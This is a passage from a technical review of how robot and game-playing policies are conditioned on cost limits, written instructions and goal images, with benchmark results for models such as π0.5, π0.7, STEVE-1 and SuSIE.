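Their method predicts a target return instead of asking the user for one. For each limit, a small network predicts a suitable return, trained on recordings with low costs of that kind and fairly high returns. Another network weights these predictions, and the system multiplies them into one distribution, from which it samples the target. Unless the weights correct for it, the combination favours the more certain prediction rather than the stricter limit. Suppose one network predicts 80, give or take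 10, and another predicts 60, give or take 5. With equal weights, the combined prediction is centred on 64. If the uncertainties were swapped, it would be centred on 76, well above what the second limit seems to allow.

A version of CDT adapted to several limits exceeded at least one of them, on average, in 9 of 10 tasks. CORMA exceeded none, though its highest cost was between 89 and 98 percent of the limit. Without the return predictions, it exceeded a limit on 6 tasks. On a drone task, Ni and colleagues also tested combinations of limits not used in training. CORMA stayed within all three, while the other methods' violations grew as the combinations became less similar to those in training.

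### Combining constraints learned separately

In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) study constraints that a trajectory either satisfies or does not, such as "block A ends up above block B". They train their model, Decision Diffuser, on trajectories each labeled with one constraint, but it can combine several constraints at run time.

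The model plans a sequence of future states by diffusion. A second network works out which action leads from the current state to the next planned one. Training hides the label a quarter of the time so that guidance is possible. For a plan *x* and constraints *y*₁ and *y*₂, the combination rule is

**p(x | y₁, y₂) ∝ p(x) × [p(x | y₁) ÷ p(x)] × [p(x | y₂) ÷ p(x)]**

Each ratio measures how much more common a plan is under one constraint than it is overall. Suppose a robot's path can end at the centre of a field, in a ring around it, or far outside, each with probability one third. Under "end inside the large circle", the ratios are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Under "end outside the small circle", they are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. Only the ring has a product above zero, because it is the only ending that satisfies both constraints. In the diffusion steps, the model adds together the changes in direction that the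 constraints cause, then applies classifier-free guidance as it would for a single condition.

The rule assumes that the constraints are independent given the plan, meaning that once the plan is known, learning that it satisfies one constraint reveals nothing more about the other. This is reasonable for a finished plan, since the plan determines whether the path ends in the ring. But the model also applies the rule to half-finished, noisy plans, where knowing that the path ends inside the large circle changes the odds that it ends outside the small one. Ajay and colleagues report that the assumption need not hold strictly, provided that some plan can satisfy all the constraints. If no plan can, the robot behaves incoherently. The demonstrations must also show varied ways of meeting each constraint, or the plans that meet one may never overlap with those that meet another.

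In a test with these two circles, Decision Diffuser satisfied each constraint every time when it was applied alone, and satisfied both together 91.3 percent of the time. A harder test used a simulated robot arm, four blocks and 10,000 expert demonstrations.

| Task | One constraint | Several constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Rearranging | 62.7% | 67.2% |

Combining constraints did not increase the failure rate here, but the arm failed in more than three attempts out of ten even with a single constraint. Ajay and colleagues tried a simpler way of combining conditions in a related test with a four-legged robot. They added the labels for two gaits and gave the network the sum as one condition, which it had never seen in training, and the robot produced no recognisable gait.

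Reversing the sign of a constraint's term steers the model away from satisfying that constraint. Ajay and colleagues demonstrate this with "A above B, and not B above A", which is an easy case because the first condition already implies the second.

### Prohibitions in words

People usually state limits in words, as in "place any food except the chips on the plate". Vision-language-action models handle such instructions badly. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces NegaBench, a simulated test with 10 scenarios. The instructions rule out objects, properties such as a colour, or destinations, and some combine several exclusions. An attempt succeeds only if the robot completes the task without doing anything forbidden. The robot model π0.5 succeeded in 2.6 percent of attempts in simulation and 12.4 percent on real robots.

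A robot picking at random from a hamburger, fries and chips would avoid the chips two times in three. A success rate as low as 2.6 percent suggests that naming the forbidden object makes the robot more likely to pick it. Li and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the vision-language models on which robot models are built. They cite NegBench, a 2025 test in which such models struggled to tell included from excluded content in images.

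This is partly because training recordings come with descriptions of what the robot did, so "chips" nearly always accompanies a robot reaching for chips. But a recording of a robot picking up the hamburger is also an example of obeying "anything except the chips", and Li and colleagues use it that way. They pair each prohibition with instructions that would satisfy it and one that would violate it. They add small layers that learn to detect a prohibition and shift the model's internal representation of it towards that of a permitted instruction. Further training makes the model process the image as it would for that permitted instruction. The original network stays unchanged, and the method needs no new robot recordings.

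Success rose to 88.5 percent on NegaBench and 88.8 percent on real robots. The method adapts a model to a chosen set of prohibitions, so these results do not show whether the model would follow unfamiliar ones. The failure rate is also still above 11 percent, which is high when the forbidden object is dangerous, such as a knife.

An alternative leaves the robot model unchanged. In one of Li and colleagues' comparison systems, a separate vision-language model uses the scene to rewrite the prohibition as a positive command. The robot never receives the word "chips", but its safety depends on the rewriting.

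### Average compliance and single episodes

A constrained decision problem limits the average cost per episode. If the limit is 10, a robot that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 100 in the tenth still complies, even though the tenth episode is the one that matters when the cost counts injuries or wrecked cars.

An example that Liu and colleagues give to justify CDT's random element also strengthens the objection. In it, an unrecorded action has a cost of 10, but the policy wrongly predicts that it is safe and the most rewarding. If the policy always takes the action that looks best, its average cost is 10. If it chooses actions in proportion to reward, it takes the bad action half the time and its average cost is 5. Under a limit of 5, the second policy complies on average but incurs twice the limit in half of its episodes.

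One reply is that the cost-to-go acts within each episode. A robot that has used most of its budget receives a smaller target and can become more careful. In a deterministic environment with full joint coverage and an exact model, every episode meets the request, not just the average. But the correction comes after the cost, so it cannot undo a single serious accident. It also requires the robot to detect each cost as it happens.

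Users can also request a cost below the most they can tolerate. Because costs are never negative, a policy with an average cost of 5 can reach a cost of 10 in at most half its episodes. To guarantee that fewer than one episode in 100 reaches 10, the average has to be below 0.1. The training data may have little coverage of such a strict request, and meeting it usually sacrifices return. Checking that a policy stays within its limit also takes many trials, because a policy that breaks its limit in 14 percent of episodes still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 in a row.

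When a limit must hold every time, developers can add a filter or planner outside the model and use the condition to choose among the behaviours it allows. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the filter's predictions and the robot's sensors are. Liu and colleagues claim no rigorous guarantee for CDT and acknowledge that zero violations are still difficult to achieve.

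## Instructions in words

A program can add up the rewards and costs in a recording, but people or other models have to supply the sentence that describes it. However, a sentence can specify an object, a place and an order of steps, which a target return or a cost limit cannot.

### From a sentence to a movement

A VLA begins as a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to answer questions about images. An encoder turns each camera image into tokens, the vectors that the network processes as a sequence. The words of the instruction become tokens in the same sequence. Through attention, the step in which a transformer combines information across tokens, the token for "cup" can take in information from the image patches that show a cup. In some models, information can also pass from the word to those patches.

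In π0.7, a smaller network called an action expert uses the processed tokens to produce the next 50 steps of motor commands, which cover one second on most of the robots that Ai and colleagues used. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these steps before the model predicts again.

In training, the instruction replaces the outcome label ω in the loss from the first section. Ai and colleagues collected recordings and then added a description to each segment, such as "open the fridge door", so their instructions are hindsight labels. In many other datasets, an operator receives the task first and performs it repeatedly in the same scene.

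Later models built on RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Its developers wrote each robot action as a string of numbers, so that a vision-language model could output movements the way it outputs text, and trained it on web data alongside robot recordings. OpenVLA, a freely available model of the same kind, followed in 2024. π0, also from 2024, replaced the strings with continuous movements, and π0.5 (2025) added web data to the training. π0.7 appeared in April 2026, and in October Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. NEO-VLA, described in DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), drops the separate image encoder and feeds pixels almost directly into the main network.

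### Three abilities behind one success rate

Suppose a user tells a robot to put the fork in the drawer, and it puts the cup on the tray, as it has done many times in this kitchen. The model may not connect the word "fork" with the right object, or it may make that connection and still produce the usual movement. In another attempt, the robot might reach for the fork and drop it. A success rate counts all three as the same failure, and it counts a success even when the robot would have put the fork in the drawer whatever the user said.

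*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reaching for the right object from finishing the task. It uses scenes from LIBERO, a public set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks on which most VLA developers report scores. The models had trained on these scenes but received new instructions that were equally feasible there.

| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the scene's usual task instead |
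|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Clumsiness explains only part of this. When Fang and colleagues removed the usual task's object from one group of scenes and repeated the same instructions, π0.5's success rate on the new task rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent.

Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether a model has matched a word to an object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another and left the instruction unchanged. Five of six VLAs closed the gripper almost exclusively where the object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Its attention had followed the object, with the tokens for the object's name attending to the new position 6.4 times as strongly as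 to the average part of the image, whereas in π0 the new position got about average attention.

Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the attention in π0.5 to test whether the information it carries affects the action, since attention alone does not prove this. The instruction can reach the action tokens directly or through the image tokens, which attend to the instruction first. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the path through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct path raised it to 64. The direct path had apparently learned to link each instruction to a fixed place. In the original scenes, where that place is correct, the model reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even without the direct path.

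A second test kept the scene the same but requested a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the scene's usual object, as if the instruction had not changed. The π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. Their movements depended on the instruction, but they still didn't carry it out.

### When the image gives the task away

The identity from the first section explains why a model may learn to ignore words. With an instruction ℓ as the label, it reads

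**P(a | s, ℓ) = β(a | s) × P(ℓ | s, a) ÷ P(ℓ | s)**

If every recording of a scene carries the same instruction, P(ℓ | s, a) and P(ℓ | s) are both 1, so conditioning on the instruction gives the behaviour policy. The network can then reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring the instruction. The data contain no examples of any other instruction in that scene, so the network's response to one depends on how it generalises.

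Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, derive the same result and express it as a limit on information:

**MI(ℓ ; a | s) ≤ H(ℓ | s)**

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. H(ℓ | s) is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the scene. It is zero when each scene has one task, and about 3.3 bits when each scene has ten equally common tasks.

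LIBERO is a natural test because its Goal suite uses one scene for ten tasks, while in the other suites below the scene usually identifies the task. Lian and colleagues trained a model that never received instructions. Fang and colleagues took models trained with instructions and removed the instructions at run time. With instructions, all the models scored between 92 and 99 percent on every suite.

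| Suite | Trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Long | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

A robot that always did the same one of the ten Goal tasks would score 10 percent, and these models scored almost exactly that. The first column shows that the other suites can be solved from the images alone. The remaining columns show that models trained with instructions rely on the images, though π0.5 relies on them less than OpenVLA-OFT does.

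### What the high scores measured

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks in LIBERO are the training tasks with slightly shifted objects. Their extended benchmark moves the objects further, rewords the instructions and changes the tasks. Models that had scored above 90 percent on LIBERO fell to zero or nearly zero when the positions or tasks changed. The exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38 percent of the time on the Goal suite after objects had moved.

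In individual trials, some movements depended little on the instruction. A robot told to pick up the salad dressing made nearly the same movement when the instruction was replaced with "xxx", and it grasped at empty air when the bottle was gone. Another failure involved combining tasks. One model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when a single instruction asked for both.

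*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Reworded instructions lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. This relatively small drop doesn't show that the models understood paraphrases well, because when "tomato sauce" replaced "alphabet soup" in the request, success fell almost to zero and the robots tended to fetch the soup.

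Fei and colleagues also removed the instructions from OpenVLA-OFT and report a large drop only on the Long suite, while Fang and colleagues found a large drop only on Goal. Fang and colleagues' result is easier to explain, since Goal is the suite where the scene doesn't determine the task. It also agrees with the results from the model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions.

The earlier scores of 95 percent or more are therefore good evidence that a model can carry out familiar tasks in familiar scenes, but only weak evidence that it follows instructions. Newer results, such as the overall score of 89.7 percent that DoNews reports for NEO-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, need the same caution, because a model that ignores words will also pass a test that paraphrases its instructions. *LangGap* (2026) offers a stricter test, with 99 tasks that pair each tabletop layout with many different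 instructions.

### How much the wording matters

When a model does use the instruction, a small change of wording can make it fail. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in 100 percent of trials when told to "switch on the stove" but in 2 percent when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" in another request lowered its success rate by 56 points. π0's success rate was 44 points higher with "pepsi" than with "Pepsi".

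Some of these effects hold across tasks, but others reverse. Calling an eggplant purple raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Generic words such as "can" and "drink" generally did worse than an object's everyday name, even when that name never appeared in the training instructions.

This seems to contradict the finding that models barely react to rewording. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) also found that abstract rephrasing had comparatively little effect inside π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, while empty instructions and changed directions had a strong effect. Much of the disagreement may arise because averages hide occasional failures. In Watts and Cui's tests, π0.5 still succeeded 93.6 percent of the time on ordinary paraphrases of familiar tasks, because only a few of them contained a word the model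 failed on.

The effect of wording also depends on whether the model was fine-tuned on the task. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrasings that differed by one edit. For tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, success rates differed significantly in 44 percent of the pairs. For other tasks, they did so in 5 percent, about what chance alone would produce at their significance threshold. Deliberately convoluted wording cut success on the fine-tuned tasks from 97 to 47 percent but made no measurable difference on the others. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to respond to particular phrases, and only for the tasks it covered.

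Watts and Cui also searched for the best phrasing of each task. In each of three rounds, a vision-language model proposed 16 phrasings, and a simulator measured how well the robot did with each. The next round built on those scores. For π0, the search takes about 1,700 trials per task. They then tested the best-scoring phrasing again, partly on object layouts that the search had not used.

With standard instructions, π0 did 21 points better on tasks whose nouns all appeared in its training language than on the rest, but the best phrasings cut that gap to 3 points. Much of its apparent inability to do new tasks was therefore a failure to respond to their names. Searching for better phrasings helped π0.5 less. Its success on tasks outside the fine-tuning data rose from 52 to 66 percent, still far below the 99 percent it reached on familiar ones.

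### Instructions that go against habit

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six consecutive instructions for tasks such as tidying objects, using furniture and wiping up spills. The rooms were cluttered enough to allow many tasks, so the model could not infer the task from the image alone. π0.7 followed a large share of the instructions and did much better than π0.5 and π0.6.

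They also varied the difficulty of the language. All three models handled requests like "pick up the spoon". On requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", π0.7 did clearly better than the other two, and its lead grew when it was also given images of the intended result, generated by another model.

"Reverse Bussing" is a more direct test of whether instructions can override behavior learned from the training data. In that data, robots clearing a table put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a bussing bin. The test instruction reversed this, asking the robot to put seven dishes or utensils in the trash bin and five pieces of trash in the bussing bin. The score was the number of objects in the requested bin, so a robot that sorted them as in training would score zero. π0.7 did far better than the earlier models. In a second test, the robot had to move food from the microwave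 to the fridge, although every recording of that task showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. Generated images were critical in this test, so words alone were not always enough.

π0.7 needed step-by-step coaching for longer tasks, such as getting a sweet potato into the air fryer. Simply asking it to cook the potato would not have worked, because the task has several stages and takes up to five minutes. With coaching, the robot could also empty an air fryer and toast a bagel, while earlier models did very poorly because they couldn't follow the individual steps. Ai and colleagues then trained a second model on the coaching sessions to give the instructions. With this second model, the robot performed about as well as with a human coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements.

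π0.7 remains sensitive to how people explain a task. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, the researcher Lucy Shi recalls an early air fryer experiment with a 5 percent success rate. After about half an hour of work on the explanation, it rose to 95 percent. This is an anecdote about one task, but it fits what Watts and Cui measured on older models.

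Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80 percent on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, compared with more than 90 percent on many familiar tasks. They caution that their dataset is too large for anyone to be sure a task is new, because parts of the task may appear in the data under another description.

### Comparing the remedies

Paraphrases are the simplest addition to the training data. The π0 model in Watts and Cui's study came from *From Intention to Execution* (2025) and had trained on several phrasings of each task. Watts and Cui found that the paraphrases improved its success on naturally phrased requests by 20 percent in relative terms, but the large swings remained. Paraphrases also cannot stop a model from ignoring instructions. Ten phrasings of one task make the words harder to predict from the scene, but all ten are paired with the same movement,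 so the words still carry no information about what to do.

For that, the training data must include different tasks in the same scene. *CAST* (2025) creates such examples from existing recordings by adding labels for other things the robot could have done. When distracting objects made several tasks plausible, the resulting model succeeded twice as often as one trained on the original descriptions alone. Variety seems to have helped π0.7 as well. Removing the fifth of its robot data with the most diverse tasks hurt its performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

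Mixing language and image tasks into robot training protects what the model already knows about words and images. According to DoNews, NEO-VLA lost its ability to understand and produce text when its developers fine-tuned it only on robot actions, and it succeeded in 10.7 percent of trials in randomised scenes. When they added language and image tasks, it succeeded in 69.4 percent. That test measures how well the robot copes with new scenes, not whether it follows a changed instruction. π0.5 also trained on web data, but it still reached for a moved object's old position while its attention was on the object. *LA4VLA* (2026) proposes pretraining on instructions and actions without images, so that the model cannot rely on the scene.

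Guidance needs no new data. Fang and colleagues compute the movement with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference. Suppose the gripper would move 10 cm to the right without an instruction, towards the usual object, and 4 cm to the right with one. Doubling the 6 cm difference moves the gripper 2 cm to the left, towards the object the user named.

On the new instructions in familiar scenes, exaggerating the difference between π0.5's predictions with and without the instruction raised the share of trials in which it touched the right object from 30.8 to 40.5 percent. Its success rate rose from 13.2 to 16.8 percent. When a separately trained image-only model made the prediction without the instruction, these figures reached 46.3 and 21.7 percent. OpenVLA-OFT barely improved with the simpler version, touching the right object in 5.8 percent of trials, up from 4.7. A model that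 ignores its instruction makes nearly the same movement with and without it, so there is little difference to exaggerate. Lian and colleagues use a similar contrast in training, rewarding the model when its actions carry information about the instruction that the image does not. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55.2 to 66.5 percent.

Exaggerating the whole instruction can also strengthen the wrong part of its effect. In π0.5, the same words draw the arm both towards the object and towards where it used to be. Zhang and colleagues measure these two effects separately by blocking each path in turn, then amplify the pull towards the object and subtract the pull towards its old place. On LIBERO tasks with moved objects, π0.5's success rate rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent, with little loss on the original tasks. The method requires three predictions at each step instead of one,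 and it can only amplify a link between word and object that the model already has. π0 never reached the moved object, whichever path they blocked.

Rewriting changes only the instruction. Watts and Cui collected 5,453 scored phrasings and had a language model condense them into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" rather than "dish", or replacing "onto" with "on". Another language model rewrites the user's request once before the robot moves, which takes about 4 to 20 seconds in total.

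They tested the rules on 12 tasks that had not been used to develop them. For some of the requests, 37 people watched a video of a task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult or a robot to do it. π0 succeeded on 23 percent of these requests as written and on 28 to 29 percent after rewriting. Across all the sets of reworded requests, rewriting raised the success rate by 16 to 27 percent in relative terms, but the robot still failed at least two-thirds of the time. Part of the gain did not depend on the rules, since a rewriter without them also helped with some kinds of request.

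Rewriting requests raised π0.5's success rate on familiar tasks from 93.6 to 97.8 percent, largely by replacing a few words. Changing "hot plate" and similar terms to "stove" raised success by 45 points on the requests that contained them. The rewriting rules made no difference on tasks outside the fine-tuning data, where wording had hardly affected π0.5's behavior. All of these tests took place in simulation.

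## Goals given as images

Image goals let developers train on robot recordings without a person having to write instructions for them. Each later frame of a trajectory shows a scene that the robot reached, so it can serve as the goal for the steps before it. In BridgeData V2, a public collection of more than 60,000 robot recordings, about a quarter have no description.

### How far ahead the picture lies

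What the model learns depends on how far ahead the goal frame is. In the cup example, suppose the goal is a photograph taken half a second later, with the gripper closed on the handle. Only a handle grasp leads to that picture, so the identity from the first section gives 0.2 × 1 ÷ 0.2 = 1, and the model grasps the handle every time. If the goal is a photograph of the delivered cup, either grasp could have led to it, so the share of handle grasps is 31 percent, as it was for the label "delivery".

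When the goal is near, the model only has to predict the movement that leads from the current image to the goal image. Ai and colleagues call this an "inverse dynamics" problem and found that π0.7 trained significantly faster with such goal images. They included goal images in only 25 percent of the training examples, presumably so that the model would also learn to act without them.

Distant goals make training noisier. STEVE-1, a Minecraft model by Lifshitz and colleagues, performed best when trained with goals at most about 200 steps ahead, or 10 seconds of play. Beyond that, the actions were less and less related to the goal.

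### The table and the curtains

Suppose a user wants a robot to set the table and gives it a photograph from an earlier dinner. The photograph specifies details that the words "set the table" don't, such as the gap between fork and plate and the direction of the cup's handle. It also shows open curtains, evening light and a newspaper on a chair, without indicating which details matter.

Suppose a goal photograph shows open curtains, but the curtains in the robot's room are closed. The network's response depends on its training recordings. If some of them show a robot opening curtains, the photograph also serves as a request to open them. If the curtains never moved in any recording, they looked the same in every goal frame as at the start, so the training data contains no example of such a difference. The network may ignore it, or it may move the robot badly at the table because of it.

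In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), a robot with three objects on its table succeeded 40 percent of the time when given goal photographs and 70 percent when given a more abstract visual prompt. To make each photograph, a person first had to do the task by hand and could easily nudge the neighbouring objects. The paper suggests that these accidental shifts distracted the robot, but does not test this separately.

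A drawing of a goal can leave out irrelevant details, such as curtains. *RT-Sketch* (2024) trained a robot on recordings paired with computer-generated sketches of their goals, so that users could draw what they wanted. On simple tasks, the robot did about as well as robots given photographs or instructions, and it did better when the scene contained distracting objects or the instruction was ambiguous.

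### STEVE-1 and its successors

STEVE-1 lets users type a goal, which it converts into a visual one. It relies on MineCLIP, a model that learned from online Minecraft videos and their captions to represent texts and 16-frame clips as comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. STEVE-1's policy learned to reach goals given as clip embeddings. A second, small network learned to turn a text's embedding into the embedding of a matching clip. To train this network, Lifshitz and colleagues paired 2,000 instructions with clips by hand, which took a few hours, and used MineCLIP to find clips for 8,000 more.

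STEVE-1's results were a large advance in 2023. With a suitable instruction, it collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without a goal. Compared with a version of VPT that took text directly, it collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood in half the playing time. Much of this improvement came from guidance, which multiplied the amount of dirt by 7.5 and the amount of wood by 15. The best guidance settings correspond to a β of about 6 to 8 on RECAP's scale, far stronger than the guidance used with π∗0.6.

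STEVE-1 often did better with a hand-picked clip than with text. A clip shows the behaviour more precisely, and converting text may lose part of its meaning. But clips also carried accidental details. The clip for "build a tower" showed a tower of logs, which is probably why the agent sometimes gathered logs before building a small tower. In other cases the agent followed the clip too loosely. After a clip of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch it.

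Longer tasks needed a sequence of goals. STEVE-1 almost never built a tower or made wooden planks when given only the final goal. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked first for the materials and then for the final goal, it built the tower 50 percent of the time and made the planks 70 percent of the time.

STEVE-1 adds the numbers representing the goal to those representing the current image. In *Optimus-2*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) consider this too crude for open-ended requests. Their agent keeps the goal in words. A multimodal language model reads it together with the current image and a summary of earlier observations and actions, and VPT's action layers turn the model's output into actions. The table shows the average number of items collected. GROOT is an earlier agent that takes a video as its goal.

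| Item | STEVE-1, with text | GROOT | Optimus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 11.0 | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| Seeds | 5.1 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Dirt | 10.0 | 19.7 | 26.7 |
| Stone | 3.2 | 19.0 | 25.7 |

Optimus-2's advantage was clearest on freely worded requests. When asked for a diamond pickaxe this way, it succeeded 16 percent of the time, while STEVE-1 never did. The gap was small on long tasks that a planner had already divided into steps. Optimus-2 completed 13 percent of the diamond tasks, compared with 11 percent for the best system built on STEVE-1. *Optimus-3* (2025) improved on Optimus-2 by at most two points in any group of long tasks.

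The architecture explains only part of the improvement, because Optimus-2 also learned to imitate STEVE-1's successful runs. Li and colleagues produced 25,000 training videos by running STEVE-1 on written tasks and keeping the successes that took less than two minutes. When trained without these videos, Optimus-2 collected 89 percent less stone.

### Drawing the goal during the task

Nobody can photograph a result that does not exist yet. Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, therefore had a model draw the next goal. Their system, SuSIE, has two parts:

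- **An image editor.** They started from InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures according to written requests. They trained it to turn the current frame and an instruction into a frame from slightly later. This needs no record of actions, so they could add 75,000 clips of people handling objects.
- **A policy.** It learned from robot recordings to reach frames a short time ahead, and never receives the instruction.

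At run time, the image-editing model generates a subgoal image, the policy acts towards it for a fixed number of steps, and the model then generates another from the new view. Because the model edits an image of the current scene, details such as closed curtains should stay the same in the subgoal.

Dividing the work between an image editor and a policy does not by itself improve on plain imitation. Suppose 20 percent of the recordings for an instruction show a handle grasp. An editor that is trained only on those recordings and reproduces their distribution exactly will draw the gripper at the handle 20 percent of the time. If the policy follows each picture exactly, the robot will grasp the handle as often as it would under plain imitation. Any improvement has to come from the editor's other training data or from the policy having an easier task.

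Black and colleagues found evidence for both. An editor that was not pretrained on internet images consistently produced poor subgoals. Leaving the clips of people out of training lowered success from 50 to 30 percent on a task with a bell pepper against an unfamiliar background. To test the policy's role, they trained a similar policy to reach more distant goals and gave it a real photograph of the finished task.

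| Setting | Real photograph of the final result | Generated subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 83% | 87% |
| Bell pepper, unfamiliar background | 5% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar tabletop | 78% | 88% |
| Simulation | 66% | 95% |

The photograph was correct and the subgoals were only predictions, yet the subgoals did better in every setting. They showed the robot where to put its gripper on the way. RT-2-X, a model with 55 billion parameters and far more robot data, averaged 43, 0 and 75 percent in the three real settings. (Every success rate for an individual real task is a multiple of 10 percent, so there were probably few trials of each.)

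SuSIE's editor and policy are trained separately, so the editor has no information about what the policy can do. Black and colleagues note that this design in effect treats anything reached in the recordings as something the policy can reach.

### π0.7's image generator

Ai and colleagues built π0.7's generator the same way, starting from BAGEL, an image model with 14 billion parameters. The generator receives the current camera views, the instruction for the current step and the requested quality, speed and mistake labels. It generates images of the scene at the end of the step, as the robot's front and wrist cameras would see it. The wrist views can show how to hold a fridge handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify.

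The system requests a new image when the step changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. The robot keeps working towards the old image while the new one is generated, which takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 chips.

Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to handle goals at various distances and imperfect images. A quarter of the real images came from the end of the step, and the rest came from a random moment in the next four seconds. The team also added examples with generated images in place of real ones. The recorded movement may have led to a somewhat different scene from the generated one, so these images are not strict hindsight labels. Training on them probably teaches the model to treat a goal image as approximate. The team also hid the step's instruction in 30 percent of the examples with images, since the image often contains the same information in more detail.

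### With and without subgoal images

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with and without generated images on several kinds of task. The images helped with unusual references such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", probably because the generator's pretraining on web images lets it identify the object the user means. π0.7 then receives an image of the gripper at the spoon along with the phrase.

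Generated images were also critical in "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the previous section's test, where food had to go back to the fridge. A picture of the plate in the fridge conflicts with the usual movement more directly than a sentence does.

Ai and colleagues tested shirt folding on two heavy UR5e arms, for which they had no laundry recordings. All their shirt-folding data came from smaller robots, whose operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 used a vertical grasp that suits the longer arms. Generated images improved its performance significantly, and with them it reached 85.6 percent of the possible progress score and folded 80 percent of the shirts successfully. Ten expert operators who had never folded a shirt with these arms made three attempts each and reached 90.9 percent progress and 80.6 percent success.

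The images made little difference on short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping headphones, where the words already described the action well enough.

*ForeAct* (2026) tested generated subgoals on the older model π0 and measured their effect separately from that of step-by-step instructions. π0 alone succeeded 46.5 percent of the time on real tasks. Adding instructions from a vision-language model raised this to 57.1 percent, and the full system with generated images reached 87.4 percent.

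### Impossible, wrong and outdated pictures

A generated goal image may show a scene that no robot movement can produce, a problem that real goal frames avoid because a robot has already reached them. *Ego2Act* (2026) lists such errors in generated videos of hands at work, including duplicated objects and hands that pass through closed lids. In *MultiModal Action Conditioned Video Generation* (2025), a wooden chopping board gradually faded into a wooden table. More training data helps, as in *FOCA* (2026), where a video model produced false details after training on 40 percent of a small set of demonstrations and more plausible futures after training on all of them.

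Black and colleagues found that SuSIE's policy coped fairly well with invented background objects, apparently because it relied mainly on the gripper and the target. Misplacing the gripper or the target is more serious, even if the image looks perfect. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) tested two existing robot policies with goal images from several editors. The policies succeeded less often with images from Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5, which top general image-quality rankings, than with images from much smaller models that the team had fine-tuned for the purpose. The gap was larger on tasks with several steps. The team's method first predicts where the objects are and where they will end up, then draws the image to match.

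A picture can also show something possible but omit the crucial step. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) describes this failure in models that predict a video and the robot's actions together. For example, the predicted video might show a gripper holding a block over a box but never releasing it. The predicted actions match the video, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

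*GreenWAM* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often failures come from a wrong picture. This model also predicts video alongside its actions, and its developers reviewed 20 failures in familiar scenes and 20 in altered ones. In the familiar scenes, 19 of the 20 predicted videos correctly showed what the robot then did, including the mistake. In the altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from misjudging the scene, either because the video did not match what happened or because the robot went for the wrong object. Better pictures should therefore help mostly in unfamiliar scenes.

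A goal image can become outdated even if it was correct when generated. By the time π0.7 replaces its image, the camera view used to generate it can be more than five seconds old. If someone moves a cup in the meantime, the image still shows the gripper at the cup's old position, and the robot may complete ten or more rounds of prediction with that image as its goal. ForeAct generates an image in 0.33 seconds, which allows more frequent updates. Cutting generation from eight steps to one or two would save more time but causes severe visual errors.

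Frequent subgoal updates do not help if the generator repeats its mistake. In *FF-JEPA* (2026), an agent pushes a T-shaped block, and in 29 percent of episodes its pusher left the camera's view. The predicted subgoals kept showing the pusher beside the block, and the agent did not recover. In another test, about 88 percent of failures ended with the robot stuck against an obstacle, where it received the same subgoal at every update.

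The timing of the pictured moment matters too. A frame from a fixed interval ahead may show an arm halfway through a movement. *SVA-WAM* (2026) instead predicts a series of pictures, each showing the end of a subtask. Generated subgoals may be unreachable or badly timed, so *PILOT* (2026) uses a second model to predict the results of candidate actions before the robot moves. This can rule out movements that would not work, but the robot still needs a reachable goal.

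## Demonstrations as the condition

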